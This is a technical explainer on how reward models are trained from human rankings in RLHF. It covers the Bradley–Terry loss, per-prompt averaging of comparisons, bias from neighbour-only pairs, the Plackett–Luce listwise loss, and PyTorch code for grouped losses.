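# Margins and per-prompt weighting in training reward models from human rankings

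## How does a reward model learn from human rankings?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The method suits goals that are easier to recognise than to write down. For example, although nobody has a formula for clarity, most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer.

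Margins and per-prompt weighting change the reward model's loss, the formula that measures how badly its scores fit the comparisons. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The usual loss does not depend on how strongly an annotator prefers one answer to another, and it gives a prompt with nine ranked answers far more influence than a prompt with two. Both facts follow from the algebra of the loss.

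### The three stages

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it on example answers. The developers sample completions (answers) from this model for a large set of prompts and pay annotators to compare the completions. They then train the reward model on these comparisons. Finally, they train the policy, the language model that will become the assistant, to get high scores from the reward model.

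In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they used this method at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts. Annotators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on internet text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is correct. RLHF is still used for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

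A reward model is usually a language model with one part changed. In the common design, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, the network reads the prompt and one completion together. A small linear layer on top then turns the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number, which is the completion's score.

### What annotators produce

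The simplest label is a single choice between two completions. Annotators can also rank K completions from best to worst, as they did for InstructGPT with K between four and nine. Or they can rate each completion separately, say from 1 to 5, and developers then turn the ratings into comparisons. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose derivatives pair the highest-rated completion for a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

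Other interfaces collect a choice and its strength in one step. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through "A is better" and "tie" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. But Anthropic's researchers reduced each rating to a binary label before training the reward model, and Lambert notes that others did the same.

Whatever the annotator filled in, the training set usually ends up as a list of comparisons, each with a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the completion is better than the rejected one. Both may be wrong, but the pair is still useful if one is less wrong.

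### From a choice to a loss

The standard loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item i has some positive strength p(i), and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability

P(i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. A neural network's output can be negative, however, so the reward-model version sets p(i) = exp(r(i)), where r(i) is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(i)) then gives

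P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = σ(r(i) − r(j)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice depends only on the reward gap Δ, which is the chosen completion's score minus the rejected one's. This probability is σ(Δ), which equals 0.50 when Δ = 0, 0.73 when Δ = 1 and 0.95 when Δ = 3.

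Training looks for scores that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product of many σ(Δ) terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns something to maximise into something to minimise. For one comparison the result is the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.05 when the preferred response scores three points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) call this loss the standard objective in pairwise reward modelling in *When Distance Distracts*. Lambert describes the model behind it as a useful approximation of human preferences, but it cannot represent every pattern of preferences. For example, if a population mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of a single score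 to each response can fit those preferences.

Adding a constant c to the score of every completion for a prompt changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the gap between two completions becomes (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c), which is still r(A) − r(B). The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and we can't determine from the comparisons alone whether a 2.3 on a cooking question is better than a 1.1 on a legal one. Before training the policy, Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that human-written example answers averaged 0.

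**The gradient.** How hard does one comparison push on the scores? The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is

d loss / dΔ = −σ(−Δ) = σ(Δ) − 1.

The minus sign means that widening the gap always lowers the loss. The size of the gradient is 0.88 at Δ = −2, where the model has the pair in the wrong order, and falls to 0.5 at Δ = 0, 0.27 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 3. Pairs that the model gets wrong or can barely separate therefore have the most influence on training. But the gradient never reaches zero, and a single comparison doesn't specify how wide the gap should be.

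If several annotators judge the same pair and a share q choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when the score gap Δ satisfies σ(Δ) = q, that is, at Δ = log(q / (1 − q)). If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the best gap is almost exactly 1. In line with this, Ouyang and colleagues read the difference in scores as the log odds that an annotator prefers one completion. The gap describes how reliably people choose A, which is not quite the same as how much better they think A is, since all 100 annotators could prefer A only slightly. With one judgement per pair, the network has to infer this reliability from how people judged similar pairs.

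By the chain rule, the change in the network's parameters is σ(Δ) − 1, the push on the gap, multiplied by the gradient of the gap itself. Xie and colleagues show that this gradient is larger when the network's internal representations of the two completions are farther apart. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal Δ, they found that the pairs with more distant representations still produced larger updates. Two programs that differ in one faulty line may therefore get a weak correction even when the model ranks them wrongly.

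### One ranking, six pairs

If an annotator ranks four completions A, B, C and D from best to worst, the ranking implies six pairwise comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. In general, a ranking of K completions yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Suppose the reward model currently gives A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 2 and 0.

| Pair (chosen, rejected) | Gap Δ | Probability σ(Δ) | Loss | Size of push |
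|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A, D | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B, C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| B, D | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| C, D | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Each completion takes part in three pairs, and the pushes from those pairs add up. The net push is 0.59 upward for A, 0.35 upward for B, 0.65 downward for C and 0.29 downward for D. These sum to zero because the loss cannot move all four scores together. The largest push from any pair separates B from C, because they are the only two completions the model still scores equally.

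Converting a ranking into pairs loses the strength of each preference. An annotator who found A, B and C excellent and D dangerous produces the same six pairs, with the same losses, as one who found only A any good. The conversion also discards the distance between ranks, which gives at least a weak hint of strength. A and D are three places apart and A and B are adjacent, but if all the responses have equal scores, the loss pushes the scores in both pairs apart equally strongly. One way to restore information about strength is to subtract a margin from the score gap inside the loss.

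Giving every pair equal weight in the loss also distorts the balance between prompts. Two completions give one pair, four give six, and nine give thirty-six. A prompt with nine ranked completions therefore counts six times as much as a prompt with four and thirty-six times as much as a prompt with two, only because an annotator ranked more completions for it.

### From scores to a policy

The usual way to optimise the policy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy generates a completion, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy to make high-scoring completions more likely. The objective subtracts a KL penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. This penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing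 onto a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that the best policy π under the KL-penalised objective satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x,

where y is a completion and π_ref is the starting model. The prompt-only term cancels in the gap between two completions, so DPO can put the difference of the two log-ratios in place of Δ in the Bradley–Terry loss and adjust π directly.

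The weighting by σ(−Δ) therefore carries over to DPO, as do most changes to the loss that use margins or weights. Rafailov and colleagues also show that rewards differing only by a prompt-dependent constant have the same optimal policy. But doubling every score has the same effect on the PPO objective as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point. A change to the loss that widens the gaps between scores can alter the policy in this way even if every pair keeps its order.

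### Measuring the result

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons outside the training set in which the reward model gives the chosen completion the higher score. Guessing gets 50%, and human disagreement keeps the highest achievable accuracy well below 100%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of annotators at a time and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training data and 69.6% for the new ones. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement caps accuracy at 60 to 70% on older public test sets. A one-point improvement therefore matters more than it would if 100% were achievable. Accuracy depends only on the sign of Δ, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5.

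Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench avoids some of the noise by using pairs in which the chosen answer is better for a checkable reason, such as correct code paired with buggy code. It covers ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must give its highest score to the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). Its scoring also considers the size of the gaps, and a reward model does better when the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among its scores for the right ones.

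Best-of-n selection tests a reward model in use without training a policy. A language model writes n completions for a prompt, and the reward model's highest-scoring completion becomes the answer. Only the order of the scores matters, so the reward model can learn any transformation of the true reward that preserves the ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) calls this property order consistency. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on mathematics, coding, factual and other tasks, and the average result had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

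The policy's win rate is the measure closest to what a user would notice. It is the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers the policy's answer to that of a fixed baseline. Human judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Some studies instead report scores on standard tasks, which track reward-model accuracy much less closely than best-of-n results do. When Malik and colleagues trained policies by PPO with 17 different reward models, the policies performed about equally well for all reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, as long as the reward model and the policy descended from the same model and trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

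## Why do prompts with many ranked answers dominate, and what does averaging fix?

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings, they first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. The model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training comparisons too closely and did worse on new ones. They reported this problem, not the imbalance between a prompt with 36 comparisons and one with six, and fixed it by grouping each prompt's comparisons and averaging them. Lambert says this is now the typical practice. Grouping and averaging solve different problems, and some datasets need only one of them.

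### Overfitting in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings to collect comparisons faster. With 33,207 training prompts and four to nine completions for each, they had roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before removing ties.

The reward model overfit in a single pass over the shuffled comparisons. They attribute this to repetition, because a completion in a ranking of K appears in K − 1 comparisons, which is three when K = 4 and eight when K = 9. After shuffling, those comparisons almost always fall into different training steps, so the network is updated on the same text up to eight times in one pass. Training for more than one epoch (a full pass through the data) also quickly made the validation loss worse, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Lambert notes that most people still train reward models for only one epoch.

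The remedy was to treat all the comparisons from one prompt as a single element of the batch. The loss for a prompt is then

L = −(1 / C(K,2)) × Σ log σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which completion i ranks above completion j, and C(K,2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of such pairs. Each training step used 64 prompts, hence at most 576 completions and 2,304 comparisons. One pass took about 520 steps, and each completion influenced exactly one of them.

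Grouping also saves computation. A completion's score doesn't depend on which completion it is compared with, so the network has to compute it only once. Scoring nine completions pair by pair takes 72 computations, two for each of the 36 pairs, and grouping reduces this to nine. For K completions, grouping reduces the number of computations by a factor of K − 1.

Ouyang and colleagues report that with grouping, the reward model no longer overfitted and had much better validation accuracy and loss, but they give no figures for the shuffled version. Grouping may also have changed the number of training steps. If the shuffled version used 64 comparisons per step instead of 64 prompts, one pass would have taken about 3,100 to 18,700 steps. Those extra steps could have caused some of the overfitting, in which case a larger batch of shuffled comparisons would have reduced it. *Cheems* (2025), which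 describes a reward model for Chinese, uses grouped batches and cites the InstructGPT finding as the reason. Its ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, test how the dataset was built, not the batching.

InstructGPT's labelling interface encouraged annotators to give the same rank to completions that seemed about equally good. The developers then dropped the tied pairs from training, which leaves a small ambiguity about what to divide the loss by. If A, B and C tie for first place above D, only three of the six pairs remain. Dividing their summed loss by six gives this prompt half the normal weight, while dividing by three, which is per-prompt averaging in the strict sense, gives it full weight.

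Tied pairs can also stay in the training set. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), Nakano and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the two possible outcomes for each tie. The resulting loss is lowest when both completions have the same score, so training on a tie brings the two scores closer instead of separating them as an ordinary comparison does.

### Grouping and weighting are separate remedies

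Lambert presents the InstructGPT loss as one remedy that reduces overfitting and stops prompts with many completions from dominating. Ouyang and colleagues mention only overfitting and the amount of computation. It is easy to achieve either of the effects Lambert describes without the other.

Suppose a training step contains one prompt with nine completions and one with four. Grouped batching puts all 42 comparisons (36 and 6) into this step, so no completion appears again in a later step. But if the code takes a flat mean over the 42 comparisons, the nine-completion prompt gets 36/42, or 86%, of the weight and the four-completion prompt gets 14%. Per-prompt averaging gives them 50% each. A developer could instead shuffle the comparisons and multiply each by 1/36 or 1/6 according to its prompt. The two prompts would then have equal total weight, but the network would still process each completion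 in eight or three separate steps.

The equation in the InstructGPT paper obscures this distinction because it puts the factor 1/C(K,2) in front of an average over the whole dataset, where it can only be a constant. Since K differs from prompt to prompt, the factor has to go inside the average to balance the prompts.

If K is the same for every prompt, the prompts are balanced from the start. With four completions everywhere, the factor multiplies the whole loss by 1/6 and changes nothing about the relative weights. Under plain gradient descent this would make every step six times smaller. InstructGPT's developers used Adam, an optimiser that changes each parameter by

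step = −η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying every gradient by 1/6 multiplies both m and √v by 1/6, and the factor cancels apart from the effect of ε. Adam can't cancel the imbalance between a nine-answer and a four-answer prompt in the same way, because it sees only their combined gradient.

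A constant factor still matters if the loss has other terms. *Cheems*, for example, adds a penalty on the square of each score to keep scores near zero. Dividing only the comparison term by six makes the penalty six times stronger relative to it. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, also depends on the scale of the loss.

Neither remedy has any effect when each prompt has only one comparison. A dataset stored as a flat list of comparisons may contain the same prompt and completions in many rows, so it is worth checking for repeated prompts.

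### The push on each completion

The previous section added up the pushes on four completions by hand. The general formula shows what the averaging does to each of them. Number the completions of a prompt from 1 (best) to K (worst). The upward push on the completion at rank k is minus the derivative of L with respect to its score:

push(k) = 2/(K(K − 1)) × [Σ σ(r(j) − r(k)) − Σ σ(r(k) − r(i))].

The sum over j covers the completions ranked below k. Each of them raises k's score, most strongly when the model currently scores that completion above k. The sum over i covers the completions ranked above k, each of which lowers k's score.

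If all scores are equal, as they roughly are at the start of training, every σ is 1/2. There are K − k completions below rank k and k − 1 above it, so

push(k) = (K + 1 − 2k) / (K(K − 1)).

The best completion gets an upward push of 1/K and the worst gets an equal push downward. With four completions, the pushes are 1/4, 1/12, −1/12 and −1/4. With nine, the middle completion gets no push, because its comparisons with the four below it and the four above it cancel.

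Without division by the number of pairs, the best of K completions would get a push of (K − 1)/2, which is 4 for the best of nine, 1.5 for the best of four and 0.5 for the winner of a single comparison. The imbalance between prompts therefore affects individual answers too, and the best of nine is pushed eight times as hard as the winner of a single comparison. Per-prompt averaging reverses the order. The best of nine gets 1/9 and the winner of a single comparison still gets 1/2, although the best of nine beat eight rivals and the other winner beat only one.

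A compromise between these two extremes is to multiply each pair's loss by 1/(K − 1). The best completion then starts with a push of 1/2 for any K, and every completion has the same total weight, spread over its K − 1 comparisons.

### How much should a long ranking count?

A ranking of nine completions gives more information than a ranking of four, which is a reason to question giving them the same weight. Nine completions have 362,880 possible orders, so identifying one takes log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Four completions have 24 possible orders, or about 4.6 bits. By this count, the longer ranking contains about four times as much information.

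A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons and a ranking of four yields six, but the longer ranking carries less than six times as much information because comparisons within a ranking overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third comparison adds nothing. On average, each comparison carries about half a bit in the ranking of nine and about three quarters of a bit in the ranking of four. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that every order was equally likely beforehand and that the annotator made no mistakes.

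A more direct measure is how precisely a ranking determines the underlying scores. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, studied a simpler problem in which many users each rank some items from a fixed collection, such as films, and a statistician tries to recover a score for every item. One of their lower bounds on the error contains the factor

1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)/K.

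For items of equal quality, this factor measures how much information a ranking gives about each item in it. It is 0.25 for a single comparison, 0.48 for a ranking of four and 0.69 for a ranking of nine. Multiplying by the number of items gives 1.9 for the ranking of four and 6.2 for the ranking of nine, which is 3.2 times as much. When Hajek and colleagues analyze rankings broken into pairs, they give each pair from a ranking of K items the weight 1/(K − 1), so that the ranking counts in proportion to its number of items.

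The table compares how these rules treat a prompt with nine completions and one with four. The last two rows show methods that train on only some of the pairs.

| Rule | Weight of each pair used | Share of nine-answer prompt | Share of four-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per pair | 1 | 86% | 14% |
| Equal weight per completion | 1/(K − 1) | 69% | 31% |
| Equal weight per prompt | 2/(K(K − 1)) | 50% | 50% |
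| Neighbouring ranks only | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Non-overlapping pairs only | 1 | 67% | 33% |

Reward modeling differs from the film problem because each completion usually appears in only one ranking, and the model must score new completions to new prompts. The model learns something more about bread from a ninth answer to a question about bread, but it may learn more from an answer to a question about tax law.

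A standard calculation from statistics makes this trade-off explicit. Suppose that the developers want the average training signal over all prompts, and that they chose K without regard to what the prompt was. The signal from a single prompt differs from this average for two reasons: prompts differ from one another, with variance a, and the few completions sampled for a prompt represent it only roughly, with a variance of about b/K. The second variance shrinks with K and not with the number of pairs, because all the pairs reuse the same K completions. The least noisy average gives each prompt a weight proportional to

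1 / (a + b/K).

If prompts differ greatly, a dominates and the best weights are nearly equal. If sampling noise dominates, the best weight is proportional to K, so the nine-answer prompt should count 2.25 times as much as the four-answer one. No values of a and b justify the flat mean's six-to-one ratio. Per-prompt averaging is therefore a sensible default, and weighting each prompt by its number of answers is a reasonable alternative when the prompts are similar.

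The case for equal weights per prompt is stronger when K depends on the kind of prompt. Annotators might rank nine short chat replies but only four long reports, because reports take longer to read. A flat mean would train the reward model mostly on chat, even if half of the prompts asked for reports.

Long rankings also dominate held-out accuracy when it is computed over all comparisons. *Cheems* therefore reports a second measure, the share of prompts for which the reward model orders every pair correctly. Each prompt counts once in this measure, but long rankings are harder to get entirely right. On the benchmark's open-source prompts, the *Cheems* reward model ordered 85.7% of pairs correctly but got every pair right for only 50.8% of prompts. The result of comparing a flat mean with per-prompt averaging could depend on which average the developers use for the test set.

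### Training on only some of the pairs

A developer can also reduce repetition by discarding some comparisons. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked each scientist to rate five research hypotheses that language models had generated from that scientist's own papers. The scientists rated each hypothesis on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The researchers turned these ratings into comparisons between hypotheses rated by the same scientist, and trained a reward model on them.

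Five ranked hypotheses yield ten comparisons. When Bao and colleagues included comparisons that follow from others by transitivity in the training data, their model reached nearly 90% accuracy on the training set but stayed below 60% on the test set. They therefore kept only the four comparisons between neighbouring ranks, such as first against second. They also excluded ties, which raised accuracy.

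The finding fits InstructGPT's explanation. Each hypothesis appears four times when all ten comparisons are used, but only once or twice when only neighbours are compared. But dropping the inferable comparisons changes the data as well as the amount of repetition. A run that put all ten comparisons into one training step would show whether the extra comparisons are harmful in themselves or only when they are spread across separate steps.

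Memorisation may not account for the whole 30-point gap. Bao and colleagues also removed transitive relations from their test set, so it consists of comparisons between neighbours, which are generally the hardest to get right. A model trained on all ten comparisons has easier ones in its training set, such as best against worst, so it would score higher on that set even without memorising anything. The gain on unseen comparisons may also have been modest. In a later experiment that compared base models, the one they chose settled at about 61% on the test set, while the overfitted version scored "below 60%".

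Using only neighbouring ranks has another drawback, a bias that more data can't remove. Consider three answers, A, B and C, with Bradley–Terry strengths of 4, 1 and 1. In a direct comparison, people prefer A to B by odds of four to one. Suppose annotators produce rankings by repeatedly picking the best remaining answer, with probabilities proportional to strength (the Plackett–Luce model, which the next section explains). A is then directly above B in 46.7% of rankings and directly below B in 16.7%. In the rest, C is between them, so a method that compares only neighbours ignores the pair. In the comparisons it keeps, A beats B by odds of only 2.8 to one. A reward model fitted to them would learn a gap of log 2.8 ≈ 1.03 between A and B instead of the correct log 4 ≈ 1.39.

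The answers keep their order in this example, so best-of-n selection would work just as well, but PPO would do worse because smaller gaps between scores have the same effect as a stronger KL penalty.

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) states a general condition, proved in earlier work, for avoiding this bias. A method that compares an item with any lower-ranked item must compare it with every lower-ranked item and give those comparisons equal weight. Using all pairs meets the condition. Comparing only the best item with each of the others also meets it, but loses the order among the rest. Comparing only neighbours does not meet it, because the best item is compared with the second but not with the third.

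For complete rankings, the overlap between comparisons doesn't bias the scores, because each comparison taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. But the overlap does make the comparisons dependent on each other. If three answers are equally good, A beats C half the time overall but two thirds of the time in rankings where A beats B, because an annotator who overrates A does so in both comparisons. Thirty-six overlapping comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than 36 separate judgements, though they support the same scores. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) shows that treating overlapping comparisons as independent performs about as well as a Plackett–Luce loss on the whole ranking.

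That reassurance does not extend to partial rankings, in which annotators leave some items unordered. Khetan and Oh note that weighting every pair from a partial ranking equally can produce wrong scores even with unlimited data. They derive weights that avoid the error, and these help most when the rankings vary widely in size. InstructGPT's rankings became partial when the developers dropped the ties, so the theory doesn't guarantee that equal weighting gives correct scores for them. It doesn't show that the scores were biased either, because Khetan and Oh assume that the data collector decides in advance which items stay unordered, whereas annotators declare a tie when two answers seem equally good.

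Developers who can't group their batches can drop comparisons more safely by pairing up the completions at random so that no completion appears twice. A ranking of nine then gives four comparisons, with one completion left over, and a ranking of four gives two. These comparisons are independent of one another, and no completion reappears in a later step, even after shuffling. Because the pairs are chosen at random rather than by rank, this method avoids the bias of the neighbour method. Hajek and colleagues proved that, in the film problem, scores fitted to such pairs are within a logarithmic factor of the best possible accuracy, provided that the items each user ranks are a random selection. In reward model training, the method leaves 32 of the 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine unused. A second epoch with new random pairs could recover some of the lost information, but it would also repeat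 completions.

### Writing the grouped loss

Lambert's example code for the standard loss takes one list of chosen completions and one list of rejected ones, and averages over all pairs in the batch. This is correct if each prompt has one pair. For rankings, the data has to keep each prompt's completions together. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* describes a format in which each record holds one prompt and a list of its completions with their ranks. For Llama 3, Meta packed each prompt's two or three ranked responses into a single row of training text.

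With the completions sorted from best to worst, the loss takes only a few lines of PyTorch:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def grouped_loss(scores, sizes):
    # scores: one number per completion, prompt after prompt,
    #         sorted from best to worst within each prompt (no ties)
    # sizes:  completions per prompt, for example [9, 4]
    per_prompt = []
    for r in scores.split(sizes):
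        i, j = torch.triu_indices(len(r), len(r), offset=1)
        per_prompt.append(-F.logsigmoid(r[i] - r[j]).mean())
    return torch.stack(per_prompt).mean()
```

The call to `triu_indices` lists every pair in which i ranks above j. The `mean()` inside the loop divides by the prompt's number of pairs, and the `mean()` at the end gives each prompt the same weight. The developer shahules786 published a loss function on GitHub with the same structure and an added penalty on the squared scores.

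The easiest mistake is to pool the pair losses from all prompts and average them once. The code still runs and the loss still falls, but the nine-answer prompt gets 86% of the weight again. One way to catch this is to give the function equal scores for all the answers to a nine-answer prompt and a four-answer prompt, then inspect the gradients. The best completions should have gradients of −1/18 and −1/8, respectively. These are the pushes of 1/9 and 1/4 from above, halved because there are two prompts and with the sign reversed because a negative gradient raises the score.

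A subtler version of the mistake appears when training runs on several devices. Suppose each device has room for 36 completions, and one holds four nine-answer prompts while another holds nine four-answer prompts. Each device correctly averages over its own prompts, and the training framework then averages the two gradients. Each nine-answer prompt gets 1/8 of the total weight and each four-answer prompt gets 1/18, although all thirteen prompts should get 1/13. A nine-answer prompt therefore has 2.25 times the weight of a four-answer prompt, which in this case is the same as weighting every completion equally. In general, a prompt's weight depends on which other prompts are on the same device.

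To correct this, each device should add up its per-prompt losses and divide by the number of prompts on all devices together:

```python
# n_total: prompts in this training step, counted over all devices
loss = n_devices * torch.stack(per_prompt).sum() / n_total
```

The factor `n_devices` compensates for the framework's averaging. When one device processes a large batch in smaller pieces and adds up the gradients, the divisor must also be the number of prompts in the whole step.

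Grouping needs more memory, because the network must keep its intermediate results for all K completions until it has computed the loss. If a prompt's completions don't fit into the current batch, *Cheems* moves the excess ones to a later batch and skips the comparisons between the two parts. Each completion still takes part in only one training step, but splitting nine completions into five and four leaves only 10 + 6 = 16 of the 36 comparisons. A developer who wants to keep all 36 can first compute the nine scores without storing intermediate results, then work out the push on each score from the formula above, and finally process the completions again one at a time, multiplying each one's gradient by its push. This scores every completion twice, which still takes far less computation than scoring all 36 pairs separately.

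## Is it better to model the whole ranking at once?

A developer can give the whole ranking one probability and train on that, usually with the Plackett–Luce model, instead of splitting the ranking into pairs. This uses the data slightly more efficiently if people rank in the way the model assumes, but near-duplicate answers break that assumption. The few direct comparisons of the two methods have found no consistent winner.

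### A ranking as a series of choices

Suppose an annotator ranks three completions as A, B, C. The model treats this as two choices. The annotator first picked A from all three, then picked B from the remaining two. In each choice, the probability of picking a completion is its strength, exp(r), divided by the total strength of all the completions still available.

If the reward model gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Then

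P(A first) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.665

P(B next) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.731

P(A, B, C) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

The loss is −log 0.486 = 0.72. For K completions, numbered from best to worst, it is

loss = −Σ log [exp(r(k)) / (exp(r(k)) + exp(r(k+1)) + … + exp(r(K)))],

where k runs from 1 to K − 1. The last completion needs no term of its own because by then it is the only one left. With K = 2 there is a single term, exp(r(1)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2))) = σ(r(1) − r(2)), which is the Bradley–Terry model again.

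The three pairs in this ranking have losses of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.13, with a mean of 0.25. The Plackett–Luce loss of 0.72 is a sum over two choices, so it should be compared with the sum over pairs, which is slightly larger at 0.75. The sum over pairs can never be smaller, because it penalises overlapping comparisons separately. For the choice of A, Plackett–Luce gives log(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), while the two pairs that include A give log(1 + e⁻¹) + log(1 + e⁻²), which equals log(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³).

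The literature calls this a K-wise or listwise loss. "Listwise" is ambiguous because *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses it for a plain sum of pairwise losses.

In code, the only change from the grouped pairwise loss is inside the loop:

```python
def plackett_luce_loss(scores, sizes):
    # same inputs as grouped_loss: sorted best to worst, no ties
    per_prompt = []
    for r in scores.split(sizes):
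        log_totals = torch.logcumsumexp(r.flip(0), dim=0).flip(0)
        per_prompt.append((log_totals - r).sum())
    return torch.stack(per_prompt).mean()
```

The whole-ranking loss should be 0.72 for completions scored 2, 1 and 0, listed from best to worst. It needs all K scores at once, so a prompt's completions have to be in the same batch. If an annotator ranks only the top few completions, the later terms can be left out. Ties are harder to handle because the model gives them no probability, whereas with pairs a developer can drop the tied ones and keep the rest.

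### Where the two losses push

A completion gains from the choice it won and loses a little in every choice it took part in. Its upward push is

push(k) = 1 − Σ P(c, k),

where c runs from 1 to k, and P(c, k) is the probability that the model gave completion k in choice c. (For the worst completion, the sum includes the trivial last choice, whose probability of 1 cancels the 1 in front.)

To compare this with per-prompt averaging of pairs, divide it by the number of choices, K − 1. With four completions and equal scores, the pushes are:

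| Rank | Averaged pairs | Plackett–Luce ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.36 |

The best completion gets the same push of 1/K under both losses, whatever K is, but Plackett–Luce puts more of the downward push on the worst completion. In a ranking of four, the worst completion loses all three choices, including a last one against a single rival, where the model initially gives it a 50% chance of winning. In a ranking of nine, the worst completion starts with about twice the push of the best under Plackett–Luce.

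The asymmetry can grow once the scores have spread out. Suppose the reward model scores the best of nine completions far below the other eight. Averaged pairs push that completion's score up by 8/36 = 0.22, while Plackett–Luce (divided by eight) pushes it up by only 0.125, because the completion won just one choice. If the model instead scores the worst completion far above the others, averaged pairs push its score down by 0.22 and Plackett–Luce by 1. Plackett–Luce's asymmetry therefore suits a reward model that has to catch bad answers better than one that has to find the best of sixteen.

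Under Plackett–Luce, prompts with longer rankings still count for more unless each ranking's loss is divided by K − 1, the number of choices it contains. A nine-answer prompt has eight choices and a four-answer prompt has three, so counting choices equally gives them 73% and 27% of the weight, a smaller imbalance than the 86% and 14% from unaveraged pairs. Dividing by K − 1 makes the prompts roughly equal, as per-prompt averaging does for pairs. One argument against dividing is that, if the model is correct, the undivided loss weights each ranking by how much information it provides about the scores.

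### How much efficiency is there to gain?

The main theoretical comparison is *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and completion, and that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly. Training then only has to find the weights, which corresponds to freezing a language model and training just the final layer. InstructGPT's developers trained the whole network.

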